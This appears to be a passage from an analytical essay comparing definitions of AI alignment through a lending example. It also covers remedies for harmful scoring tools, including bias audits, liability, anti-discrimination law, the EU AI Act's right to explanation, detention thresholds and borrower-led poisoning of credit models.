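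LaCroix adapts this from economics, where conflicting aims alone are not enough to cause a principal–agent problem. A principal who could observe everything could, in theory, write a contract that made a selfish agent behave as the principal wanted. Even when the two want the same thing, problems can arise if they have different information. He thinks an AI system is different because it has no values of its own and follows the objective that people give it. People can never specify that objective completely, so a wrong objective can be enough to cause a problem.

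He describes misalignment along three axes, each of which can go wrong independently of the others.

**Objectives.** This axis concerns the gap between what a system optimises and what its principal wants. LaCroix's example is software that directs police patrols. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest data, which partly reflect where police patrolled before. It sends more officers to the same places, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The healthcare tool that predicted costs instead of illness had a similar problem with its objective.

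**Information.** A principal may be unable to tell what a system is doing, even if its objective is right. LaCroix borrows three forms of this problem from economics:

- *Adverse selection* means that the principal can't properly assess the system before relying on it. A bank has this problem if the vendor won't share its formulas.
- *Moral hazard* means that the principal can't observe how the system works once it is in use.
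- *Non-verifiability* means that nobody can confirm whether the results meet the objective. A lender has this problem with its refusals.

A deployer's conflict of interest belongs in the **principals** category, which covers problems that arise because different people want different things from the same system. A tool could have a perfectly specified objective and hide nothing from its owner, and still serve one group at another's expense.

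LaCroix divides principals into "shareholders" and "stakeholders". He uses "shareholders" for everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including developers, users and regulators as well as investors. Stakeholders are the people it affects. The two groups can overlap, but the van owner is only a stakeholder, while the lender is a shareholder.

He includes stakeholders because he thinks it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying with whom. Appealing to "the values of humanity" doesn't help, since people value conflicting things, and the values they share, such as fairness, are too abstract to serve as an objective for a machine. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on the stakeholder, so the lender's tool is aligned with the lender but misaligned with the van owner.

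LaCroix expects the most consequential failures to occur where shareholders and stakeholders are different people, such as when a company uses an algorithm to pursue profit at the public's expense. An account that counted only shareholders would omit those failures. Stakeholders also usually cannot inspect a system, challenge its decisions or influence its objective, and he regards this lack of information as a lack of power.

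This broad usage dates back to at least 2018, the year of Christiano's essay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls an AI system misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", who include the designer, the user and other people the system affects. The paper describes unfairness and bias in machine learning as alignment problems.

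But their explanation of misalignment fits design errors better than conflicts of interest. They say that designers fail to foresee every situation, decide that a more complete specification would cost too much, or lack the techniques to implement one. The second reason could cover the employer that won't spend $100,000 on repairing its screener. None of the three covers the lender that wants to sell the loan with collateral, because it specified its own goal correctly and left out the borrower's. LaCroix's third axis does cover that case.

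### Can someone be a principal without delegating anything?

In *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of the textbook, Nyrup (2026) objects that LaCroix counts too many people as affected by delegation. Nyrup imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies rare minerals for microchips, without ever having used any technology made with them. Her death is a grave injustice, but Nyrup doubts that it helps to describe it as a problem of delegating tasks to AI, because a central part of the injustice is that she was completely excluded from that delegation.

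Nyrup thinks the objectives axis captures what is appealing about the usual idea of alignment. He suggests keeping the term "value alignment problem" for that axis and treating it as part of a broader class of problems about delegating tasks to AI systems. He concedes this may be a quibble about terminology. Under his proposal, the lender that profits from a harmful loan has no alignment problem, although it may well be treating the borrower wrongly.

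LaCroix's own earlier work gives the objection some support. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) says that a principal–agent problem can arise when a principal appoints an agent to act for them. One of his examples is a homeowner who wants the best price but hires an estate agent who may prefer a quick sale at a lower one.

An estate agent who gets an unusually high price has served the homeowner well at the buyer's expense. The buyer may feel cheated, but the agent has not failed them, because the agent was working for the homeowner. The van owner is in much the same position, because the lender's tool is used on the lender's behalf.

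Still, she is less remote from the tool than the child in the mine is. She applied to the lender and supplied her details, and the tool's only task was to assess her. Nyrup's objection mainly concerns people who may have no direct contact with a system. He accepts that users of an online platform fit LaCroix's account, because they and the platform's owner delegate tasks to the same system, which serves them unequally.

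The people whom scoring tools judge fall at different points between those cases. A loan applicant asks the lender for money but doesn't delegate a task to it. A job seeker who lets a recruitment site find suitable vacancies does delegate a task, even if the site mainly serves employers. A defendant is a member of the public on whose behalf the court acts. Nyrup's objection is therefore most convincing for lending and less so for the courts.

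Nyrup also questions how well the information axis fits AI. In economics, an agent usually knows more than the principal about its own behaviour and abilities, but an AI system may have no such knowledge, and a scorecard clearly has none. The differences in information that matter in lending are mostly between people and organisations.

### A constructed reply to Nyrup

The following reply to Nyrup is constructed from LaCroix's 2026 paper, but LaCroix does not give it himself.

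LaCroix's definition says that the problem arises from interactions that involve delegation, but it doesn't require everyone harmed to have delegated something. The lender's refusal of the van owner arises in this way, since the lender delegated the decision to a tool and gave it only the lender's objective. LaCroix also wants people to ask who chose a system's objective and who had no say in it, so a person's exclusion from that choice is a reason to include her in the analysis.

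If only people who take part in the delegation count, an institution could also improve its alignment by excluding more people. For example, suppose a credit union, a lender owned by its customers, has a tool that starts selling them harmful loans, which the owners did not want. Outside investors then buy the credit union and keep the tool because the loans are profitable. By Nyrup's definition, the tool is no longer misaligned, although it still harms borrowers in the same way.

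Nyrup could accept this result. The credit union's tool worked against the people it was supposed to serve, while the investors' tool isn't meant to serve the borrowers. Similarly, a client harmed by their own lawyer has a complaint that an opponent harmed by that lawyer doesn't have, even if both acts are wrong. After the sale, the borrowers' complaint is that they *ought* to have a say, or at least some protection.

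LaCroix could respond by distinguishing people who are principals from people who ought to be. But deciding who ought to be one requires a view about justice or democracy that doesn't follow from the idea of delegation. The reply is a good argument that an account of what is wrong with a tool should include the people its owner shut out, but it doesn't establish that shutting them out is a failure of delegation. The lender delegated a decision successfully, and the van owner was worse off as a result. Nyrup's usage describes her case more exactly.

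### The same loan under each definition

The table applies each definition to the van owner's two possible loans. For contrast, it also includes the bank that refused good applicants because a clerical error marked one branch's customers as defaulters.

| Definition | Unsecured loan refused | Harmful loan with collateral approved | Good applicant refused through a clerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
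| Christiano: the system tries to do what its operator wants | No failure | No failure | No failure, if the system was trying to serve the bank |
| Korinek and Balwit: direct alignment | No failure | No failure | Failure |
| Korinek and Balwit: social alignment | Probably no failure, although lending would raise total gains | Failure if the lender misled her | Failure |
| Gabriel and colleagues: no party disproportionately favoured | Probably no failure | Probably a failure | Failure, since nobody benefits |
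| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield: the reward matches the welfare of all relevant humans | Failure, since the tool ignores her welfare | Failure, for the same reason | Failure |
| LaCroix: alignment is relative to each principal | Aligned with the lender, misaligned with her | Aligned with the lender, misaligned with her | Misaligned with both |
| Nyrup: only the objectives axis counts | No failure | No failure | Failure |

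All the definitions except Christiano's count the clerical error as a failure. They differ on the case where the lender got what it wanted, and a broader definition doesn't always count that case as a failure. Social alignment, for example, takes everyone's welfare into account but probably still permits the lender's refusal.

Only Korinek and Balwit's social alignment and the scheme of Gabriel and colleagues distinguish between the two loans. Most people would probably say that a lender that turns down a loss-making loan has behaved better than one that sells a borrower a loan it expects to harm her. The other definitions classify both lenders the same way, so they are not much use for identifying the worse conduct. The two that distinguish them depend on judgements about what a society accepts or would accept, which are the hardest to check.

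### Who gets the blame

A bank that calls its pricing model misaligned can sound like a victim of its own software. Overdorf and colleagues similarly objected to calling such harms accidents. A narrow definition of misalignment makes this excuse harder to use, because if the tool was doing what the bank wanted, the bank is responsible for its own aims.

LaCroix's broader account could make it less clear who is responsible for a harm. He argues that alignment failures come less from error than from structural problems, in particular that human goals can't be fully specified and that people differ in what they know. That seems right about many tools. But if a lender decided to sell harmful loans, calling the result structural could distract from that decision. However, LaCroix also tells readers to ask who set the objective, which would lead them back to the lender.

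The narrow definition has its own risk, since a vendor could use the word "aligned" to shift responsibility to its customers. It could say that its hiring software did exactly what employers asked, and that any unfairness was the employers' responsibility. Workday's argument that employers make all the decisions is similar, though it doesn't depend on the word "aligned".

### Which experts people call

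The label can also affect who tries to solve the problem. Korinek and Balwit connect direct alignment mainly with better implementation, and social alignment with governance. If the van owner's lender asked an engineer to align its tool, the engineer might test the predictions, find them accurate and report that nothing was wrong. An economist or a consumer lawyer would be more likely to look at the contract.

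LaCroix wants one term to cover both kinds of work, so that alignment research would include the design of institutions as well as objective functions. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, Grietzer (2024) thinks a single term does more harm than good. Grietzer lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including preventing AI agents from taking over, making systems good at the tasks people specify, and ensuring that AI leads to desirable long-term outcomes for society.

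Grietzer argues that using one name for all six problems hides people's assumptions about how they are related and makes it harder to think about the market and institutional forces that shape AI. OxRec's swapped formulas were a failure at a specified task, while profitable but harmful lending is a problem about outcomes for society. A lender could get much better at making its tools do their specified tasks without improving those outcomes, and it might sell more of the harmful loans as a result.

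Grietzer also opposes adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because that suggests a good institution gets people to carry out a goal chosen in advance. That would describe credit regulation poorly, since lenders and borrowers will go on wanting different things. LaCroix could answer that he doesn't assume a single goal either, because he sees alignment as continuing negotiation between people who disagree.

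Much of this dispute is therefore about the likely effects of using a broad term. It might bring lawyers and social scientists into alignment research, or it might encourage engineers to treat political disagreements as technical problems. LaCroix and Grietzer both give plausible reasons, but neither presents evidence about how the term affects what people work on.

### Does "aligned" sound like "harmless"?

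The word "aligned" may also mislead people who have never read any of these definitions. In Christiano's sense, an aligned AI loan agent might be very good at selling borrowers harmful loans. But Gabriel and colleagues describe an influential framework for chatbots in which an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Someone who learned the word from it could reasonably assume that an "aligned" lending tool won't harm borrowers.

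The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes an interview in which Bostrom describes alignment as matching AI systems to what "the people building them are seeking to achieve". According to the essay, when people talk about what "we" want from AI, "we" means private companies for now. By Bostrom's description, a credit tool could be aligned with its vendor's aims without serving the bank, let alone the borrower.

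Christiano has worried about a related confusion, in a passage Casper quotes in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. If companies use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious, inoffensive systems, people who find those systems frustrating might associate the whole problem of alignment with making AI inoffensive, and turn against it. Casper shares this concern but rejects a sharp separation between existential safety and present-day uses.

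Stating whose goals a tool is aligned with would avoid most of this confusion. An applicant who reads that a bank's tool is "aligned" might think someone has checked whether it treats her well, but she would have much less reason to think so if she read that it is "aligned with the bank's profit target".

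## What does each diagnosis imply for remedies?

Better software would have prevented the swapped formulas in OxRec, but not the van owner's harmful loan, because the lender already had an accurate estimate of her risk. Remedying design misalignment requires finding and correcting a tool's mistakes, while remedying deployer conflict requires changing what the deployer gains from its decisions or giving the people it judges some way to resist those decisions.

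### Testing a tool where people use it

Validation means comparing a tool's predictions with what happened. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) warns deployers against relying on a vendor's figures, because the vendor has usually developed the tool for a different population or setting. One of its examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to detect a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside tests, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

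A deployer also needs to test the software it has installed. OxRec's developers had validated it on Dutch data, but the probation service then put the wrong formulas into its own system. If someone had entered the details of a few invented prisoners into both the developers' version and the probation service's, the results would have differed.

Monitoring repeats these comparisons after launch, since customers and software both change. It works less well for small groups. Suppose a lender's tool predicts that 5 per cent of borrowers will default. If 8 of the 100 borrowers from a small town default, the tool may still be right, because chance alone would produce 8 or more defaults about one time in eight. If city borrowers default at the same rate, 160 out of 2,000, the tool is almost certainly wrong. An error about a small group can therefore last longer than an error of the same size about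 a large one, even if the lender checks every month. Neither comparison includes the people the lender refused.

Even an accurate tool may not improve anyone's life. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's school dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect. A tool's effect can depend on who receives its predictions. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black defendants. The tool was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this. A deployer could find such effects by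 using the tool in a random selection of cases and comparing the results with the rest.

All these checks measure a tool against a goal that somebody has chosen. If a lender's goal is profit, its loan with collateral could pass them all.

### What New York City's bias audits measure

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law requiring companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, which took effect in 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before it uses the tools.

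The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how an auditor calculates a group's *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the share of the group selected by the share selected in the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the share selected.

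In one of the rule's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 per cent of the men score above the median, compared with 44.7 per cent of the women. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.82. The calculation does not measure whether people with high culture-fit scores do the job any better.

A tool that chose people at random would do very well in such an audit. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, 300 of them would do it well, and the employer can interview 200.

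| | Random tool | Tool that predicts performance |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 100 (20%) | 115 (23%) |
| Women selected | 100 (20%) | 85 (17%) |
| Women's impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Good workers among the 200 selected | 60 | 120 |

A bias audit covers only the first three rows, so the useless tool looks better. The other tool's lower ratio is still worth investigating, since that tool may be underrating women while predicting well overall. But an employer that reads only the audit cannot tell that one tool finds twice as many good workers as the other.

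To test whether a tool predicts performance, an auditor would need scores for people the employer hired and a later measure of their work. Ideally, the employer would ignore the scores for a while, so that some people with low scores also got jobs. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of this kind. He calls fairness in this setting "a bandage for a bandage" because the tools already cover up a broken hiring process.

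The audits have other gaps. They cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal the disadvantage to older applicants that Derek Mobley alleges in his case against Workday. Employers need an audit only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give that output more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not need one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to access the tool and what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

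Impact ratios are also unreliable for small groups. The lowest ratio in the culture-fit example is 0.33, for Asian women, but there are only 12 of them, three of whom scored above the median. A random score would produce a result that low about 7 per cent of the time. An auditor who calculates ratios for a dozen or more small groups should expect some to look alarming by chance.

An employer can also publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on an audit's findings. *Null Compliance* found that job seekers gained little from the law because the published information was hard to find and use. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's comptroller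 called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

### Making errors cost the deployer more

If a deployer tolerates an error because other people bear the cost, liability can shift some of that cost back. The employer with the faulty résumé screener lost $20 for each of its 1,000 wrongful rejections a year, too little to justify a $100,000 repair. Each rejected applicant lost $5,000. If a fraction *q* of them win full compensation, the employer gains from the repair within a year when

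1,000 × (20 + 5,000 × *q*) > 100,000,

which requires *q* to be above 1.6 per cent. The employer would have to compensate only 17 of the 1,000 people before the repair paid for itself.

Even 17 may be optimistic, because most rejected applicants don't know that a tool made a mistake. Those who do may not know whom to sue, since the courts haven't settled whether a vendor such as Workday is liable alongside the employer.

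A right of appeal can make the repair worth its cost to the employer even if few appeals succeed. If 100 of the rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes $900 of staff time, the employer spends $90,000 a year on appeals. Together with the $20,000 it was already losing, that is more than the repair would cost. But the employer could also avoid the expense of appeals by making the appeal form hard to find. Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure such staff costs. If a slightly more accurate model is much harder to explain, the extra work for reviewers could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

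Appeals help people less when an institution has assessed them correctly by its own standard. Ruth could appeal to correct a wrong credit limit in her file. But if her file is accurate and her chance of default really is 12 per cent, the official who hears her appeal will find that the bank properly applied its 10 per cent limit on default risk.

### American rules on unequal effects

Disparate-impact law does not require proof of what a deployer intended. An employer whose tool disadvantages a protected group can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. This defense raises the question of whether the tool predicts performance, but only after someone has shown an unequal effect, so the random tool in the table would never have to pass that test.

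Federal agencies have been retreating from this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give low priority to enforcing every law and regulation that includes disparate-impact liability, in lending as well as hiring. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule eliminating such liability for organisations that receive federal funding. The order doesn't repeal the employment statute, and Mobley's private lawsuit has continued. But a borrower who suspects that a lender's prices are discriminatory needs data on thousands of other borrowers to show it, and a regulator can get that data much more easily than she can.

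Some states have moved the other way. New York amended its human rights law the same month to make explicit that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the motive. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. The law also requires employers to notify employees about the AI and bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An applicant's protection therefore increasingly depends on where the job is.

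These laws can apply to both kinds of harm because the court doesn't have to decide whether the employer wanted the result. But like the lending rules, they cover only differences in outcomes between groups.

### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a more direct claim on the deployer. Under *Article 86*, the deployer must, when asked, give a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision was based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision. The corresponding article of the EU's data protection law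 covers only fully automated decisions.

An explanation is most useful for exposing an error. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of a default can point out that the record belongs to someone else. Whether an explanation helps with a conflict of interest depends on what the deployer has to disclose. The van owner who overestimated her chance of repaying at 0.85 expected to gain $350 from the loan with collateral. If the lender had told her that its own estimate was 0.70, she could have worked out that she would lose $400 on average and turned the loan down. But a borrower who has just been approved has little reason to ask for an explanation, and a list of the main elements of the decision might not include the lender's estimate.

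The Act also places duties on deployers before anyone complains. They must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

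Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the start date of the rules for high-risk systems in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a separate grace period for systems already on the market.

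The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86, which contains the right, is outside those sections. On that wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

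Both the right and the duties also depend on whether a tool counts as AI. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical methods are common in credit scoring and ranking job applicants. The European Commission's guidelines don't count very simple prediction systems as AI, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues don't think OxRec is that simple, and a credit scorecard that combines many characteristics probably isn't either. But if courts decided that tools like OxRec are ordinary statistics, two loan applicants could have different rights because their lenders used different methods.

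### Limits on what a tool may use or decide

A legislature can also ban a practice, whatever the deployer's purpose. Mondaq's *Key Legal Updates For New York Employers* reports that since 18 April 2026, employers in New York State may not ask for or use a person's credit history in employment decisions, with limited exceptions. An applicant who fell behind on her bills while out of work therefore does not have to prove that the employer meant to exclude her or that credit records are poor predictors of job performance.

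Deployers barred from using some information can often find a substitute. An employer that wanted credit history as a sign of reliability might look at gaps in employment instead, which would exclude many of the same people. Removing a variable can also introduce new errors if the rest of the model is not refitted, as when the probation service left migration background out of OxRec.

Other rules limit what a tool may decide. Bijlsma and colleagues note that the AI Act can prohibit a system for predicting reoffending if no human makes the final assessment. That protects people from an automatic decision, but a human who nearly always follows the tool may satisfy the rule without adding much protection. Immigration officers using ICE's edited tool still made the decisions, but releases fell by about half.

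### Raising the threshold for detention

No improvement in prediction can decide how much risk justifies detention. Stevenson and Mayson's survey in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), which asked people to weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime, offers a way to compare the two harms without putting a price on either. If *J* is the harm of a period in jail and *V* is the harm of the crime it might prevent, then detaining someone with a probability *p* of committing that crime does more good than harm only if

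*p* > *J* / *V*.

Suppose people think being assaulted is three times as bad as a month in jail. A month's detention is then justified only for a defendant with more than a one-in-three chance of committing an assault in that time. If they think the two are equally bad, even near-certainty is not enough. Stevenson and Mayson concluded from the answers they collected that the threshold is too high for any existing tool to meet.

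The remedy in that case is to change the threshold, not the model. Suppose a county's tool sorts defendants into ten groups, and 25 per cent of the people in the riskiest group would commit an assault within the month. If the threshold for detention is 6 per cent, the county detains that group and probably several others. If the county raises the threshold to 33 per cent, it detains nobody on the basis of the tool, even though the scores haven't changed.

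A better model could still be useful after the county has raised its threshold. Suppose the riskiest group has 100 people, and a new tool can separate 30 with a 60 per cent risk from 70 with a 10 per cent risk. The group's average risk is still 25 per cent, but the county could now justify detaining the 30. Until a tool can separate people this way, the case for detaining anyone on its advice is weak.

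The survey is limited because people who have never been to jail may misjudge how bad it is, and because their answers weigh harm to a defendant and harm to a victim equally. Someone could reasonably give the victim more weight, or give the defendant more because the law presumes him innocent. Still, a county can't avoid the comparison by leaving it out of the calculation, since a low threshold implies that a defendant's month in jail matters very little.

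Narayanan thinks public institutions should make such goals explicit and open to public oversight, and should base them on a compromise between the people affected. To explain why this is difficult, he cites a 1959 paper in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and discover their priorities only by comparing particular policies. A county might therefore get more useful answers from residents by publishing how many people it would detain at each of three thresholds, and how many crimes each would probably prevent, than by asking how much they value liberty.

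### Pushing back without the provider's help

Laws and audits need someone with authority to enforce them. Kulynych and colleagues propose *protective optimization technologies* for people who can't wait for that, or who face a provider with no incentive to change. These are methods that affected people use from outside a system to reduce, shift or expose the harm it does. Some are already in use. Uber drivers have switched off the app together to raise fares, and job applicants use software called Jobscan to edit their résumés to pass automated filters.

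Kulynych and colleagues designed a remedy for credit scoring. A lender retrains its model as new loans come in, so people who take out and repay carefully chosen loans can change what it learns. Security researchers call this *poisoning* the data, and attackers usually do it to make a model worse. Here the aim was to stop the model from wrongly refusing people with little money in the bank.

Researchers tested whether adding loans to a lender's training data could reduce wrongful refusals in a target group. They used 800 loans from a public German dataset of 1,000 to train a simulated lender's model. An algorithm then searched for the extra loans that would reduce those refusals most. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25 per cent of the training data, cut wrongful refusals by nine. When other people's loans also entered the data, the reduction was seven.

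The same ten loans made the model approve more people who would default, and this effect rose sharply from the seventh loan onwards. The bank would bear those losses and might respond in ways that hurt later applicants. The borrowers could suffer too, since a default damages their credit. Kulynych and colleagues also warn of *predatory inclusion*, in which people gain access to credit on terms that leave them worse off in the long run. If a lender charges riskier people more, helping them get loans may leave them with expensive debt.

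In the experiment, the group had the lender's training data and could obtain retrained models, advantages that real borrowers would lack, though Kulynych and colleagues argue that such attacks often work without an exact copy. The group also needs members with the right backgrounds who can afford to borrow and repay. If several groups try to influence the same system, the ones with the most money and expertise will probably succeed, and they may not be the ones the system treats worst.

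Poisoning a lender's training data with repaid loans works better against some causes of rejection than others. Repaid loans can correct a model trained without data on similar borrowers. They don't change the lender's profit threshold, so an applicant whom the model accurately scored below it gets a loan only if the poisoning makes the model overestimate her creditworthiness.

### Loyalty to whom?

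Another proposal would give AI developers fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes to a beneficiary. A fiduciary exercises judgement over matters central to another person's welfare and must do so in that person's interest. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Users can't inspect an assistant's training or monitoring, and they come to rely on it over months of use. A developer could breach its duties even if no user came to harm, for instance by tuning an assistant to keep people engaged instead of serving them.

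Lange says that control over someone's central interests is not enough to create fiduciary duties, since employers have such control over employees without being their fiduciaries. The duties arise when one party commits itself, in words or through its conduct, to serving another, who then has good reason to depend on it. Neither a bank that assesses a loan application nor an employer that screens a job seeker has undertaken to act for the applicant. This is true of Ruth's bank even though it has a great deal of control over something important to her and she cannot check its tool.

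Requiring a scoring tool's vendor to be loyal to the tool's user could even make things worse for the person being scored. In lending, the user is the bank, and a vendor that owed the bank complete loyalty would have a reason to help it sell the loan that requires collateral.

Lange confines the argument to developers and users, and takes no position on duties to the rest of society. The argument could still cover some products. Suppose a lending app presents itself as a personal adviser, learns about a borrower's finances over several months and offers to find her the best loan. If it then steers her towards the loan that pays its owner most, she has relied on something much closer to an undertaking of loyalty. The same might be true of a job-search assistant that claims to represent candidates but favours the employers who pay for it. People who simply apply to a bank or appear before a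 judge need a law that protects them even if nobody promised them loyalty.

### What the deployers can say in reply

A lender can fairly object to being required to make loans at an expected loss. Suppose a law made it offer the unsecured van loan to everyone with at least a 0.68 chance of repaying, the point at which the loan benefits the lender and borrower combined. The lender's own threshold is 0.80, and it would expect to lose $180 on each borrower with a 0.74 chance, or $18,000 on 100 such loans. It might recover that by charging $30 more to each of 600 customers who repay. If competition or a price cap prevented that, it might stop offering the loan.

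The borrowers would gain more than the lender would lose, about $590 each or $59,000 in total. That supports making the loans, but not necessarily making the lender bear the loss. The government could cover it instead, as it does when it insures mortgages. Lenders would then have less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, and some borrowers would end up with debts that harm them. Forced approvals can also hurt borrowers directly. In the simulation by Liu, Dean and colleagues, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average credit score when defaults were moderately expensive for the bank.

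Banning a harmful product can shrink access too. If the law prohibited the van owner's secured loan, borrowers with a chance of repaying between 0.33 and 0.78 would avoid a loan that hurts them on average. Those above 0.80 would get the unsecured loan, which is better for them. But those between 0.78 and 0.80 would lose a worthwhile loan, because the lender won't lend to them unsecured. If the lender charged only $100 extra for the secured loan instead of $400, that group would start at 0.74. A regulator would therefore need the lender's data to find out how many people a ban would exclude, because the number depends on the terms of the banned loan.

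Courts have a different argument, that the public includes victims. The county in the earlier example put the total harm of a month's detention at $23,000 and the harm of a crime at $50,000. Releasing 100 defendants with a 20 per cent risk would therefore avoid $2.3 million of harm and lead to 20 crimes costing $1 million. Release is better overall, but the 20 victims did not agree to the exchange, and a judge who has to face one of them may find the total unpersuasive. That is more a reason to spend some of the savings on supervision or support for victims than to ignore what detention does to the other 80 defendants.

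These objections should be quantified, but the figures tend to favour deployers. Narayanan, who wants more cost–benefit analysis of scoring systems, acknowledges that people have often used it to oppose regulation, because the costs of a rule are easier to count than its benefits. The lender's $18,000 would appear in its accounts, whereas the borrowers' $59,000, which includes the benefit to the one who kept a van on the road, would be spread among 100 people.
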